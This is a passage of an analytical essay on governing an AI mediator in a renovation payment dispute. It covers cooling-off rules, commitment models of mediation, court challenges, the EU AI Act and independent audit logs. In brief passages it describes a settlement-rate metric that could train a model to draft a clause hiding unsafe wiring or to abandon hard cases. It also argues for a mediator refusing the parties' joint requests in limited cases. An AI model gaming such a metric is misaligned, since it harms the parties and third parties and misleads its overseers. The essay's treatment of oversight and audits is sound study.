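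Ben gives up very little by agreeing. He waits a day for the other $7,000, and if Ana cancels, the two are back where they were on Sunday afternoon, except that $3,000 he never disputed is already in her account. If he refuses, it may be because he has a bill of his own to pay, or because he is afraid she will change her mind about the deal by morning, which a cooling-off period is meant to let her do. Either way, the mediator keeps the rule overnight and asks Ana again on Monday. It doesn't withdraw, because that would leave her alone with Ben when she is least able to deal with him.

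### The charge of paternalism

Ben could fairly object that he and Ana are adults, that the money is theirs, and that software shouldn't tell them how to make a deal. Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good, and a mediator that did this regularly would deprive the parties of self-determination.

Most of the refusals above protect other people. Refusing to help hide the wiring protects the buyer, and refusing to confirm limits protects contractors in other disputes. Proposing arbitration hardly overrides Ana and Ben's choice, because they still get the decision they asked for, from someone who hasn't heard their secrets.

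Keeping the cooling-off period is different because it delays something Ana has asked for, and the delay is for her benefit. John Stuart Mill thought society should almost never restrict people for their own good, but in *On Liberty* (1859) he made an exception for a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, somebody may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Mill thought the man should normally be free to take the risk once he knows the danger. The mediator is in a similar position on Sunday night, because it can wait a few hours to find out whether Ana wants this deal or just wants to go to bed.

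This defence no longer applies once the doubt has gone. Suppose Ana writes on Monday morning that she knows an arbitrator would probably award her $9,000, that she has slept on it, and that she would still rather have $3,000 and be rid of Ben. The mediator should then let her waive the rest of the period. If it kept finding new reasons to wait, it would be objecting to her decision and using doubt about her consent as a pretext.

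AFCC's standards would support a more protective mediator, because they treat an unconscionable agreement as a ground for stopping the mediation. A settlement for a third of what an arbitrator would probably award might qualify. That ground makes good sense in a divorce, where the parties may have a history of abuse and the terms may govern their children's lives for years. But Ana is a business owner with one bad debt, and she knows the arbitrator's likely figure, so the mediator should neither block her clear and rested decision nor withdraw because of it.

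A model may also doubt some people's consent more readily than others'. The *Model Standards* acknowledge that even a human mediator cannot personally ensure that every choice is free and informed. A model might learn to associate spelling mistakes with confusion, and keep asking an immigrant contractor whether she is sure while accepting the consent of a lawyer who doesn't understand what they are agreeing to. A tester can adapt the assertiveness test to detect this. If the facts are identical and the mediator delays 30% of the hesitant versions but 5% of the confident ones, it is responding to the style. Asking every party the same questions and keeping the list of mandatory rules short both help.

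The marketplace also has a self-interested reason to object to paternalism, since each waiver closes a case sooner. A sponsor that wants quick settlements will readily support the parties' autonomy when they want to waive a step, but it may be much less willing to do so when Ana and Ben ask for an extra week.

### Why withdrawing differs from forcing a procedure on people

A mediator that withdraws takes away only its own help. Ana and Ben can keep negotiating, find a mediator who will do what they want, or go to arbitration. Forcing the procedure on them would mean making them stay until they had completed it. Similarly, a plumber who won't install a boiler without a safety valve isn't forcing customers to have one, as long as they are free to refuse.

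For this to hold, the mediator has to withdraw openly, telling both parties that it is stopping and which rule it can't set aside. If it pretended to accept their request and then ignored it, or went on mediating badly in the hope that they would give up, they would be following a procedure they believed they had dropped. But if the mediator is stopping because Ana said in private that Ben had threatened her, giving that reason could put her in danger, so it can say only that it cannot continue under its rules. Under AFCC's standards, a mediator who ends a case should minimise any disadvantage to the participants and reduce the risk of harm to them afterwards. For Ana and Ben, that would mean saving their last offers, returning their documents and offering a human mediator. The mediator shouldn't tell an arbitrator who was to blame. Under the *Model Standards*, it may report, if required,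 whether the parties took part and whether they settled, but shouldn't describe how they behaved.

The mediator should also never threaten to withdraw in order to get a settlement. If it says it will leave unless Ana accepts $7,500, it is pressuring her, however politely it says so.

People who may have to withdraw need protection from being penalised for it. English arbitrators who resigned used to risk personal liability, and Browne Jacobson, a law firm, reports that the Law Commission recommended stronger protection for them. Under the Arbitration Act 2025, they are liable only if the resignation was unreasonable. An AI mediator has no money to lose, but its builder may train it or compare its versions on the share of cases that settle. Every withdrawal would then count as a failure, and training would push the model towards drafting the clause about the wiring. The builder should leave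 justified withdrawals out of the settlement rate, and have people review a sample of them so that the model can't raise its rate by abandoning difficult cases.

The difference between withdrawing and forcing is less clear when the sponsor holds the money. If the marketplace pays out only on settlements that its own mediator has drafted, then Ana, who can't afford an arbitrator, effectively has to follow the mediator's rules. If she asked to depart from them and the mediator withdrew, she would have no way to get her share. The marketplace can avoid this by paying out on any division that both parties confirm to it directly, whether or not the mediator was involved.

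Ben could then talk Ana into confirming $3,000 at midnight on Sunday, without the mediator or its cooling-off period. The marketplace could replace the cooling-off period by delaying every payment for a day, but that would restrict how the parties use their own money. The delay would apply even if they didn't use the mediator, so the marketplace would have to defend it as a term of its escrow service.

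## Why the parties may gain from a mediator they cannot release

Some rules help both parties only if nobody can drop them later. Such a rule changes what the parties do because they expect the mediator to enforce it. Once they have acted, enforcing it may benefit neither of them, and both may ask the mediator to drop it. If they know from the start that the mediator would agree, they will behave as if the rule did not exist. Economists call this a commitment problem.

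Contracts raise the same problem. Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argues that two parties may gain by committing themselves to a contract even if both will later want to change it. But a promise never to change the contract would do little to bind Ana and Ben, because they can agree to cancel that promise too. Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, observes that courts appear reluctant to enforce clauses that bar later changes, so Ana and Ben would need someone else who will refuse when they both ask for a change.

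### Ana and Ben with secret evidence

In a simplified version of their dispute, the whole $10,000 is at stake. Each party has either strong or weak evidence, with equal probability, and only that party knows which. If they don't settle, they go to trial, which costs each of them $1,000. When their evidence is equally good, the judge splits the money evenly and each keeps $4,000 after costs. When one has strong evidence and the other weak, the judge awards $7,500 to the party with strong evidence and $2,500 to the other, leaving them with $6,500 and $1,500 after costs.

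The mediator privately asks each party how strong their evidence is, and cannot check the answers. It has announced beforehand how it will use them. If both parties report weak evidence, it proposes an even split. If only one reports strong evidence, it proposes $6,500 for that party and $3,500 for the other. If both report strong evidence, it either ends the mediation, with probability r, and the case goes to trial, or it proposes an even split.

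Suppose Ana's evidence is weak and Ben reports honestly. If she is honest too, she gets $5,000 when his evidence is weak and $3,500 when it is strong, so on average she expects

½ × 5,000 + ½ × 3,500 = $4,250.

If she claims to have strong evidence, she gets $6,500 when his is weak. When his is strong, she either goes to trial and keeps $1,500 or gets an even split. On average she expects

½ × 6,500 + ½ × [1,500r + 5,000(1 − r)] = $5,750 − $1,750r.

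Reporting honestly pays at least as well as lying if r is at least 6/7 (1,500/1,750). Strong parties have no reason to lie or stay away. With r at 6/7, a strong party who reports honestly expects about $5,321, compared with $5,250 from going straight to trial. If she posed as weak, the mediator would offer her too little, and she would refuse it and go to trial anyway.

Both parties have strong evidence in a quarter of disputes, and the mediator ends mediation in six-sevenths of them, so about 21% of all disputes go to trial.

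### When both ask the mediator to continue

Now suppose both have strong evidence, both have said so, and the mediator announces that it is stopping. Each can infer that the other's evidence is strong. They would each get $5,000 from an even split and $4,000 from a trial, so they ask the mediator to continue. Neither has lied, both understand what they are asking for, and a refusal will cost them $2,000 in total. The marketplace would also want the mediator to continue, because it prefers settlements.

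If the mediator always agrees, r is effectively zero. A weak party then expects $5,750 from lying and $4,250 from honesty, so every weak party claims to have strong evidence. The reports no longer carry information, and the mediator proposes an even split every time. Strong parties refuse it, because a trial against an opponent whose evidence could be strong or weak is worth ½ × 6,500 + ½ × 4,000 = $5,250 to them. Disputes settle only when both parties have weak evidence, so 75% go to trial.

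One exception that nobody heard about would save Ana and Ben $2,000 and do no harm. But a contractor who has several disputes a year would soon notice that the mediator always comes back when asked.

### Mediators compared with arbitrators

The example is a small case of a model in *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015). In the model, two countries on the brink of war dispute a prize that fighting would shrink, and each knows whether it is strong or weak but not whether the other is. The paper compares an arbitrator, who can impose a settlement once both sides have agreed to take part, with a mediator, who can only recommend one. It finds that the best possible mediator prevents conflict exactly as often as the best possible arbitrator.

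Two ratios determine what the best mediator does. The first, λ = q/(1 − q), is the odds that a party is strong, where q is the probability that she is. The second, γ, is a strong party's gain from fighting a weak opponent divided by her loss from fighting a strong one, both measured against an even split. For Ana and Ben, λ is 1 and γ is 1,500/1,000 = 1.5. If λ were at least as large as γ, strong parties would accept an even split without any reports. When λ lies between γ/2 and γ, as it does here, the best mediator sometimes has to hide from a strong party that her opponent is weak.

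With Ana and Ben's figures, the best arbitrator would award a strong party about $6,167 against a weak one. A strong party who knows her opponent is weak would refuse that amount from a mediator, because she would keep $6,500 after a trial. So when only one party reports strong evidence, the mediator proposes $6,500 for her in seven cases out of nine and an even split in the other two, which also averages about $6,167. The mediator also proposes an even split in a third of the cases where both report strong evidence. A strong party offered an even split can work out that her opponent is strong with a probability of 60%. A trial is then worth 0.6 × 4,000 + 0.4 × 6,500 = $5,000 to her, the same as the even split, so she has no reason to refuse.

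Because of this secrecy, a party loses less by admitting that its evidence is weak. The mediator therefore need only break off two-thirds of the mediations in which both sides report strong evidence, and about 17% of disputes go to trial. In this model, parties who talk honestly to each other without a mediator cannot get the trial rate below 21%, and reaching that rate requires a shared lottery that sometimes sends them to trial.

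The mediator in this model must be able to quit, though it doesn't need the power to enforce a settlement. Hörner and colleagues assume that it minimises the chance of conflict as judged beforehand, that it can commit to quitting even when a settlement is within reach, and that conflict follows when it quits. In an online appendix, they prove that a mediator that pursues peace in every case cannot get the parties to both report honestly and accept its proposals. An arbitrator that can't quit does even worse, because strong parties won't agree to take part.

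Their evidence that real mediators make such commitments is weaker. In a data set of 134 attempts to mediate international disputes, 91 failed, and in 38 of those the mediator made no new attempt with the same two parties for at least ten years. So mediators do leave, but these may have given up without having committed to leaving in advance. The appendix also describes Kofi Annan's mediation in Kenya after the disputed election of December 2007. He warned both sides that he would not stay indefinitely. When they stalled, he suspended the talks, and they then negotiated with more urgency. Annan was using the threat of departure to extract concessions, which Ana and Ben's mediator should never do. A quitting rule is different if the mediator announces it before anyone reports and applies it whatever the parties later offer.

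Fanning (2019), in *Mediation in reputational bargaining*, reaches a related conclusion from a different model, in which some bargainers never compromise. Fanning shows that a mediator in this model achieves nothing by announcing a deal whenever both sides have privately accepted it, much as Resolution.inc looks for overlap between two sets of terms. If a flexible party accepts and hears no announcement, she learns that her opponent is probably stubborn and becomes more willing to give in, so the opponent has less reason to compromise. The mediator can help if it sometimes fails to announce a deal that both have accepted. Fanning concludes that mediators should be able to commit themselves and that nobody should reward them for early agreements.

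### How much the commitment adds

The fall from 75% to 21% overstates what Ana and Ben gain from commitment, because a mediator that can't refuse them has a better option than always proposing an even split. It can toss a coin at the start and offer the winner $6,500 and the loser $3,500, whatever they report. The winner always accepts, while the loser accepts if their evidence is weak, since a trial would be worth only $2,750 to them, and refuses if it is strong. Half of disputes then go to trial, and the mediator doesn't need secrets or the power to walk away.

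| What the mediator does | Disputes that go to trial | What a strong party expects | What a weak party expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continues when asked | 75% | $5,250 | $3,250 |
| Makes the same lopsided offer whatever the reports | 50% | $5,250 | $3,750 |
| Ends six in seven mediations with two strong reports | 21% | $5,321 | $4,250 |
| Follows the best rule in the model | 17% | $5,250 | $4,417 |

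Commitment therefore reduces the trial rate from 50% to 21%, or to 17% with the more elaborate rule. Nearly all the benefit goes to people with weak evidence. Those with strong evidence gain $71 from the simple rule and nothing from the more elaborate one, so they may not be enthusiastic about either.

### A test in the laboratory

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the model with 144 participants, mostly students. Pairs divided 100 points, which shrank to 70 if they failed to agree. In one version, they sent messages directly to each other. In another, they reported to a computer mediator that automatically followed the best rule, which was displayed throughout.

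When each player had an even chance of being strong, weak players admitted their weakness in 57% of messages to the computer and 31% of messages to each other. Yet 55% of disputes ended peacefully with the computer and 57% without it. In theory, the computer should have achieved 87.5%. In a third version, the mediators were other participants, who could decide each case as they liked, and 50% of disputes ended peacefully. The experiment supports the claim that disputants are more truthful with a committed mediator, but not the claim that this leads to more settlements than direct talks.

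Some failures came from weak players who lied, which led the computer to refuse to mediate. Others came from strong players, who, after reporting honestly, turned down more than a third of the even splits they were offered. Casella and colleagues show that the best rule is fragile, because a strong player is indifferent between accepting and refusing only if everyone is honest. In Ana and Ben's case, if one weak party in ten lies, a trial becomes worth about $5,029 to a strong party who has been offered $5,000, so she should refuse.

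The simple rule holds up better when weak parties lie. It offers a strong party an even split only when her opponent has also reported strong evidence, and she does better to accept unless more than two-thirds of weak parties are lying. The marketplace should probably prefer this rule and accept about five more trials in every hundred disputes, but it shouldn't expect the full theoretical benefit. In sessions where only one player in three was strong, the best rule did not require concealing anything, yet peace with the computer reached only 46%, against a predicted 78%.

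### Where the argument stops applying

The model fits secrets about evidence better than secrets about money. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, found that a mediator could achieve nothing that direct talks could not. Hörner and colleagues attribute the difference in results to what each side privately knows, which is how much a fight would cost it in Fey and Ramsay's model and how likely it is to win in Hörner and colleagues' model. Ana's main secret in the original dispute, that she can't afford an arbitrator, is about cost.

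A party can also often show her evidence. If Ana has dated photographs of intact tiles, she can upload them, and the mediator doesn't need to threaten trials to find out whether she is telling the truth. A quitting rule helps only with what she can't prove, such as how well her foreman would hold up as a witness. It also doesn't help with a party who sincerely overrates weak evidence, since she isn't lying.

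A more serious difficulty is that Ana and Ben can settle after the mediator leaves. They can infer from its departure that both reported strong evidence, so they have a strong reason to split the money evenly. If parties with weak evidence expect this, they can lie without risking a trial. Even if the mediator ended every mediation in which both parties reported strong evidence, honesty would be in their interest only if at least six in seven of those pairs went to trial. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) goes further, arguing that rational parties won't agree to a scheme if they know beforehand that they might renegotiate its result.

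Annan dealt with a similar problem by insisting that other governments not sponsor rival talks. The marketplace can't prevent rival mediation, because Ana and Ben can have an ordinary AI assistant mediating within minutes. To avoid forcing its procedure on them, the marketplace may pay out on any division they both confirm. A quitting rule will then work only where people rarely settle by themselves.

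### Useful rules that are not fair

Even where commitment works, it can bind a mediator to an unfair rule as firmly as to a fair one. Suppose that when both parties report weak evidence, the mediator proposes $5,200 for the contractor and $4,800 for the homeowner, because contractors bring in more commission. Ben, the homeowner, now has slightly more reason to lie when his evidence is weak, so the mediator has to end about 91% of mediations in which both parties report strong evidence, instead of 86%. About 23% of disputes go to trial. With weak evidence, Ben expects $4,150 under this rule. Although the rule is biased against him, that is still $900 more than he would get from a mediator that always continued when asked.

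The even-handed version also has a drawback, because two truthful people with strong evidence pay for a trial to deter lies that neither of them told. They might reasonably have accepted that risk before they knew what evidence they would have, but the marketplace should explain it to them at that stage.

The argument also applies only to rules that change how people behave beforehand. It could support a mandatory ban on urging anyone to settle if parties confide more in a mediator that nobody can later release to press them. Ana might not mention Monday's wages if she thought that by Saturday she would be tired enough to join Ben in asking the mediator to press them to settle. This is plausible but untested. The marketplace could test it by letting half its users waive the ban, telling everyone which version applies to them, and comparing how much each group discloses.

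## Who enforces the procedure

Suppose the mediator gets the wiring case wrong. Ana and Ben ask it to draft a promise never to mention the unsafe wiring, and it does. Ana gets her $10,000, Ben sells the house, and both give the mediator five stars. The buyer has the strongest complaint, but she doesn't know there was a mediation.

People usually discover that a rule was broken because the person harmed complains. In mediation, that person is often unaware of the harm or not part of the mediation. If the mediator hints to Ben in his private session that Ana would take $7,000, and she then settles for $7,000, she may think she simply bargained badly. If the mediator confirms both parties' limits because they asked it to, the loss falls on other contractors, each of whom loses too little to notice.

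Human mediation has the same weakness. In Wolters Kluwer's *Has a mediator ever done anyone any harm?*, Nadja Alexander asks how anybody can know what happens in a confidential process unless someone complains. She gives the example of a disbarred Vermont lawyer who set himself up as a divorce mediator in Arizona. Prosecutors charged him only after several years and multiple complaints from clients, and a jury convicted him of 23 counts of theft and one of fraud.

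Six possible enforcers each see a different part of a case.

| Enforcer | What it can see | What it can do | What it has an interest in |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mediator | The whole conversation, or one side of it if each party has a separate copy | Refuse a request or withdraw | Nothing of its own, though its training may favour settlements |
| The sponsor | Every case | Correct the mediator, compensate the parties, change the rules | Low costs, quick settlements, its reputation |
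| A court | What a party brings to it and can prove | Refuse to enforce a settlement, or set it aside | Lawful outcomes, and fewer cases to try |
| A professional body | What people report to it | Reprimand or expel a human mediator | The profession's reputation |
| A regulator | What the law lets it demand | Order changes, fine the company | The public interest, within its budget |
| An outsider | Almost nothing | Complain or sue, if she finds out | Her own safety or money |

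### The mediator and its sponsor

The mediator is present when a breach is about to happen, and it can avoid taking part in a bad deal by withdrawing. It is much less useful as a safeguard against its own mistakes. A model may draft the wiring clause without detecting that it endangers anybody, and would then have no reason to withdraw. Withdrawing also doesn't help a party whose secret has already leaked.

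The marketplace can read every transcript, compare thousands of cases and pay Ana for her loss. It has a commercial reason to look for breaches, because people who hear that the mediator leaks secrets will stop confiding in it. But that reason is weakest for breaches that nobody hears about. If the marketplace finds one, it has to pay for a remedy and perhaps admit the fault, and it can avoid both by not looking.

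The *AAAi Standards*, from the American Arbitration Association and its international centre (AAA-ICDR), show what a sponsor may commit itself to voluntarily. They call for organisations that administer disputes to make people responsible for their AI systems, keep assessing outside suppliers, and monitor how the systems perform. They don't call for an outside auditor or give people outside a dispute anywhere to complain. Internal checks may be adequate for a nonprofit whose business is resolving disputes, but they are less reassuring at a marketplace that earns commission from one of the disputants.

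### Setting a settlement aside in court

*Vitakis-Valchine v. Valchine*, decided by Florida's District Court of Appeal in 2001, is the best-known American case on mediator misconduct. In August 1999, a divorcing couple attended court-ordered mediation with lawyers on both sides. After seven or eight hours, they signed a 23-page agreement. The wife had wanted to keep the couple's frozen embryos but reluctantly agreed to let her husband dispose of them.

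A month later she asked the court to set the agreement aside. She testified that the mediator had told her the judge would never give her the embryos, had threatened to report that the talks failed because of her, and had assured her she could sign and still object to the terms later. She also said that near the end he gave everyone five minutes to finish because his daughter was leaving for law school.

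Florida's general rule was against her because it lets a party escape a contract for duress only if the pressure came from the other party, and neither the husband nor his lawyer had known of any misconduct. The Florida District Court of Appeal made an exception because a mediator in a court-ordered case is "no ordinary third party" and in effect acts as the court's agent. It sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether the mediator had substantially violated Florida's rules for mediators and, if so, whether that had led to the settlement.

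The wife established the principle but lost her case. Tetunic (2018) reports in *The Irony of Mediator as Problem Maker* that the trial court found no misconduct that justified overturning the agreement. In 2008, the husband obtained an order enforcing the part about the embryos.

Ana couldn't use the exception, because no court sent her to mediation. If the marketplace's mediator bullied her without Ben's knowledge, she would face something like the general rule. The Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of American law that Tetunic quotes, is slightly more favorable to her. It lets the victim of a third party's duress cancel the contract, unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the duress, and has given value or materially relied on the deal. Ben could well meet those conditions once he has let the marketplace release money to Ana.

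Tetunic surveys attempts to overturn settlements over a mediator's conduct and concludes that they rarely succeed. In *Allen v. Leal*, the parents of a boy whom police had shot dead said that the mediator forced them to settle. According to their lawyer, the mediator must have told them 40 times that they had no chance. A Texas court held the agreement enforceable. In *Everett v. Morgan*, a Tennessee court did set an agreement aside under ordinary fraud law, but the "mediator" was a friend of the father in that case and had pretended to be connected with the court, and the father knew of at least some of the deception.

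The survey describes selected cases and doesn't give a success rate. More usefully, it finds that courts mostly ask whether the parties signed a valid contract and had lawyers, and seldom ask whether the mediator followed her own rules. In one case, a federal court held that a party whose lawyer was present couldn't rely on a mediator's estimate of the claim's value if the estimate rested on a fact that was easy to check. Ana has no lawyer, so she might do better on that point.

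Claims about time seem easier to win than claims about pressure. In 1997, a federal court in New York refused to enforce a settlement of an age discrimination claim. The employee said that he had too little time to consider it, and that the mediator had pressured him by saying the offer would expire when the session ended. The court relied on a statute that requires a reasonable time to consider such settlements, and didn't analyse the mediator's remark. A judge could apply a similarly plain test to Ana's three days if her contract with the marketplace guaranteed them.

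Two states go further than the Florida court. Minnesota (since 1984) and Virginia (since 2002) require courts to set aside or rewrite a mediated settlement if a mediator's evident partiality or misconduct prejudiced a party's rights. In Virginia, misconduct includes failing to tell the parties at the start that the mediator doesn't give legal advice and that they may consult a lawyer. The drafters presumably had human mediators in mind, so Ana would first have to persuade a judge that the statute covers software.

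### The Singapore Convention

The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Convention on International Settlement Agreements Resulting from Mediation* (2019), usually called the Singapore Convention, requires member countries to enforce mediated settlements of international commercial disputes. Article 5 lists the grounds on which a court may refuse, and two of them concern the mediator.

Article 5(1)(e) applies if the mediator seriously breached the standards governing the mediator or the mediation, and the party resisting enforcement would not have settled without that breach. Article 5(1)(f) applies if the mediator failed to disclose circumstances that raise justifiable doubts about the mediator's impartiality or independence. That failure must have had a material impact or undue influence on a party who would not otherwise have settled.

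In both cases, the party resisting enforcement has to ask for the refusal and prove the ground, so neither ground comes up if both parties are content. A court may also refuse if it finds that enforcement would violate public policy, as enforcing a promise to hide dangerous wiring might. But the court will never see that promise unless someone asks it to enforce the settlement.

The Singapore Convention excludes consumers' household transactions, so it doesn't cover a settlement over Ben's kitchen. Suppose instead that Ana's company renovated a hotel abroad, and the mediator never disclosed that the marketplace earns most of its commission from contractors. The hotel could rely on Article 5(1)(f) if it could prove it wouldn't have signed had it known.

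Published rules would help with Article 5(1)(e), because they would probably count as standards that govern the mediation. Alexander writes that mediators around the world scrambled to work out what their standards were because of this ground. She also cites Anna Koo, who analysed four reported judgments on mediator negligence and argued that claimants could not prove a breach because there was no clear standard to measure the mediator against. Eight specific rules would provide a clear standard, but that also gives a cautious sponsor a reason to publish vague ones.

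The Singapore Convention on Mediation defines a mediator as a "third person or persons" without power to impose a solution, and it is unsettled whether an AI mediator qualifies. The company running the software might count as that person. If it doesn't, the settlement may not be enforceable under the convention. A missing mediator's signature is less of a problem, because a court can instead accept a statement from the institution that administered the mediation.

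A more practical limit is that both grounds are defences against enforcement, and the marketplace pays settlements out of escrow, so nobody needs to ask a court to enforce them. A party who discovers a breach afterwards has to sue to get her money back.

### Confidentiality as an obstacle to proof

Ana tells the mediator about Monday's wages because she expects it to keep them secret. Lawmakers protect that candour by limiting when statements made in mediation can be used as evidence in court, but those limits can also hide what the mediator did.

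California's protection of mediation confidentiality is among the strictest. In a 2015 case that Tetunic describes, a man sued his former law firm for malpractice and lost because he could not use evidence of what had happened in the mediation. The court sympathised but left any exception to the legislature. In 2014, a federal appeals court reached a similar result under Wisconsin law. A deaf man who had been sexually abused by a priest at his school attended a mediation without a lawyer and settled with the Archdiocese of Milwaukee. He later said that the archdiocese had misrepresented what it could pay and what it had paid other survivors. The court would not admit what the participants had said in the mediation, so he could not prove his claim.

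The Uniform Mediation Act, a model statute that twelve American jurisdictions had adopted by Tetunic's count, lets a party use mediation communications to challenge the resulting contract, but courts generally can't compel the mediator to testify. A federal judge in California took a middle course in 1999, after both sides had waived confidentiality. He heard the mediator's testimony in a closed session, sealed it, and released it only after deciding that its value outweighed the harm to mediation.

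Even if a court admits evidence of what a human mediator did, it may have little except the memories of people with something to lose. An AI mediator can leave a complete record, so the problem becomes who may read it. If the mediator leaked Ana's limit to Ben, the proof may be in his private session, which Ana can't read. The marketplace may be able to read it, but it would be the defendant. An independent reviewer could compare the two sessions without showing either party the other's secrets.

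### Professional bodies

Florida's Mediator Qualifications Board reprimanded the mediator in the Valchine case for giving his opinion on how the court would decide. It also expressed concern about the session's length and lack of breaks. The board didn't have to find that his misconduct caused the settlement, so it could act even though the court left the wife's agreement in place, but the reprimand didn't change that agreement.

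A reprimand works on a mediator who wants to keep practising. Software has no licence to lose, and retraining it requires the marketplace's cooperation. A professional body could discipline the staff member responsible for the cases if that person is a certified mediator, but the marketplace can avoid this by appointing someone who isn't. Professional bodies also depend on complaints. Tetunic describes partiality and interference with a party's decision as the two most common and troubling complaints. A party may notice either, but she is unlikely to notice if the mediator leaks confidential information in the other side's private session.

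### What the EU AI Act covers

Regulators can act without waiting for a victim, but only if a law covers the mediator. The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties, such as keeping logs and allowing human oversight, on systems it classifies as high-risk. Point 8(a) of Annex III includes systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It also covers similar systems used in alternative dispute resolution, which means settling disputes outside court. According to Recital 61, this second group is high-risk when the outcome of the proceedings has legal effects for the parties.

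A mediator that decides nothing will usually fall outside the high-risk category. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a procedure that ends in a voluntary agreement or a nonbinding recommendation doesn't produce legal effects in the relevant sense. Ana and Ben's mediator would therefore not count as high-risk, even though it applies law to facts when it tells them what an arbitrator would probably award.

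The answer may change if a court or other authority makes the settlement enforceable, which EU mediation law allows. The European Commission says this depends on national law and needs checking case by case. An outcome counts as binding even if it binds only one side, such as the trader. A marketplace that uses one model for both mediation and binding arbitration can't treat the arbitration as exempt just because the mediation is.

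The exemption is hard to reconcile with Ana's position. If she accepts $3,000 in full settlement, she will normally have made a contract that prevents her from claiming the rest, and most people would call that a legal effect. The Commission's draft describes mediated agreements, unlike arbitral awards, as generally lacking binding legal force. An award is easier to enforce, but the difference matters much less to Ana when the sponsor holds the money.

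The guidelines are not binding, and their wording may change. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reports that consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and that the final version is due by the end of the year. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the high-risk rules to systems listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027. A private system on the market by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

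EU consumer law adds a narrower protection. Under 2025 amendments to the directive on consumer dispute resolution, parties must be told when a dispute body uses automated means in deciding whether to take a case or how it should end, and they may ask for a human to review the outcome. This helps people whose dispute is decided by an automated system, though it may add little for those who sign their own settlement.

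International standards could fill part of the gap. UNCITRAL's *Submission from the Inclusive Global Legal Innovation Platform on Online Dispute Resolution* (2026) contains proposals from an expert group that Hong Kong's Department of Justice set up. The experts want dispute platforms to disclose their rules, submit to audits, and publish the results along with anonymised statistics on outcomes. They also want clear rules on who may read, change or destroy records.

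But the experts advised against international work on complaint systems inside online marketplaces, because countries disagree so much about consumer protection. They acknowledged that the operator's active role in such systems raises concerns about independence. Ana and Ben's mediator is part of such a system, so the proposals would not cover it, although it particularly needs them.

### An arrangement for software

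The marketplace can adopt most of these proposals without waiting for a law. It publishes the rules, marks the mandatory ones, and dates each version. Ana and Ben receive the version that applies to their case.

The marketplace keeps a sealed log of each case. It contains every message and its time, the instructions the model received, and the versions of the rules and the model. Any pressure from the marketplace to close the case would appear in the instructions. The private sessions are encrypted, and the parties know beforehand who can read them.

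To make tampering detectable, the system stores a short code with each entry, computed from that entry and the previous code. Altering an old message would change its code and every later one. If the marketplace sends the latest code to an independent auditor every hour, it can't rewrite yesterday's messages without creating a mismatch. This doesn't prove that the log was accurate to begin with, but the auditor can check that by having testers pose as disputants in a few cases and comparing what they saw with the log.

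The auditor should not depend on the marketplace's goodwill. A contractors' association and a consumer group could appoint it together for a fixed term. The marketplace would pay the auditor's fee and could not withhold it over findings it disliked. The auditor would choose the sessions itself after the cases had closed, read both sides, and publish the number of breaches of each rule without identifying anyone.

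The auditor's response to a breach depends on who was harmed. If the mediator leaked Ana's limit, the auditor tells her so that she can seek redress. If the mediator drafted the wiring clause, the auditor alerts the staff member who can warn the buyer under the exception for serious danger. If both parties are content and nobody else is worse off, the auditor leaves the settlement alone but requires the marketplace to correct the mediator.

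Outsiders also need a way to complain. Suppose the buyer gets a shock from a socket and then finds the clause among Ben's papers. She should be able to send it to the auditor, who would check the log and tell her only whether the mediator broke a rule that protects people like her. Asking complainants to identify a specific harm would discourage competitors from using complaints to gather information. Most buyers will never find such a clause, so complaints can only supplement the audits.

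Finally, the marketplace must not change the rules of a case that has begun. The ban has to cover the model and its instructions, because switching to a pushier model can change how the mediator behaves even if the published rules stay the same. If the marketplace has to fix a security hole during a case, it records the change and tells both parties. Putting the ban in the users' contract would let Ana claim damages for a breach, which a promise on a help page might not.

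### What an audit of 150 sessions can find

If 2% of sessions contain a breach, the probability that 150 randomly chosen sessions are all clean is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 0.048. An audit of 150 sessions therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. In a marketplace with 10,000 disputes a year, the auditors would read only 1.5% of them. The mediator can truthfully tell Ana that a stranger probably won't read her private session, though the possibility may still make some people less candid.

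The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every breach it reads. If it misses half of them, the probability falls to about 78%, and the auditor would need to read about 300 sessions to bring it back to 95%. If only one session in a thousand contains a breach, an audit of 150 will probably find nothing, and the auditor would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

The auditor is more likely to find errors if it reads more of the risky cases. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 disputes include a joint request to drop a rule, and that the mediator wrongly agrees in 100 of them. If the auditor reads 15 of those 500 at random, it has a more than 96% chance of finding at least one wrong agreement. It should still sample the other disputes, since it can't know in advance where every problem will be.

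If an audit of 150 sessions finds no breaches, the true breach rate could still be as high as about 2%. A clean run of tests before launch likewise doesn't rule out a low rate of breaches. A single transcript can't show whether assertive people get better proposals, so the auditor has to compare many cases or repeat the pre-launch tests.

### Who audits the auditor

One objection is that the auditor needs watching too, since it may become lazy or go easy on the marketplace in the hope of being hired again. Adding a second auditor to check the first doesn't solve this, because the second would also need watching. The enforcers that people appoint for trusts without beneficiaries raise the same problem.

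The chain is less troubling if the people in it have different interests and can check each other. The contractors' association will complain if the auditor overlooks bias against contractors, and the consumer group will do the same for homeowners. Another reader can review a sample of the sessions the auditor passed. A court can hear a claim that the marketplace broke its contract. None of them has to be perfectly trustworthy, because a breach stays hidden only if everyone who could find it fails to.

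An auditor adds more to the marketplace's own checks when the two fail for different reasons. Suppose the marketplace's checks miss half of all breaches, and an auditor reading the same sessions also misses half. If their mistakes are unrelated, a quarter of the breaches escape both. But if the auditor relies on the marketplace's software to read the transcripts, both may miss mostly the same breaches, and nearly half could escape. The auditor should therefore choose its own tools as well as its own sample.

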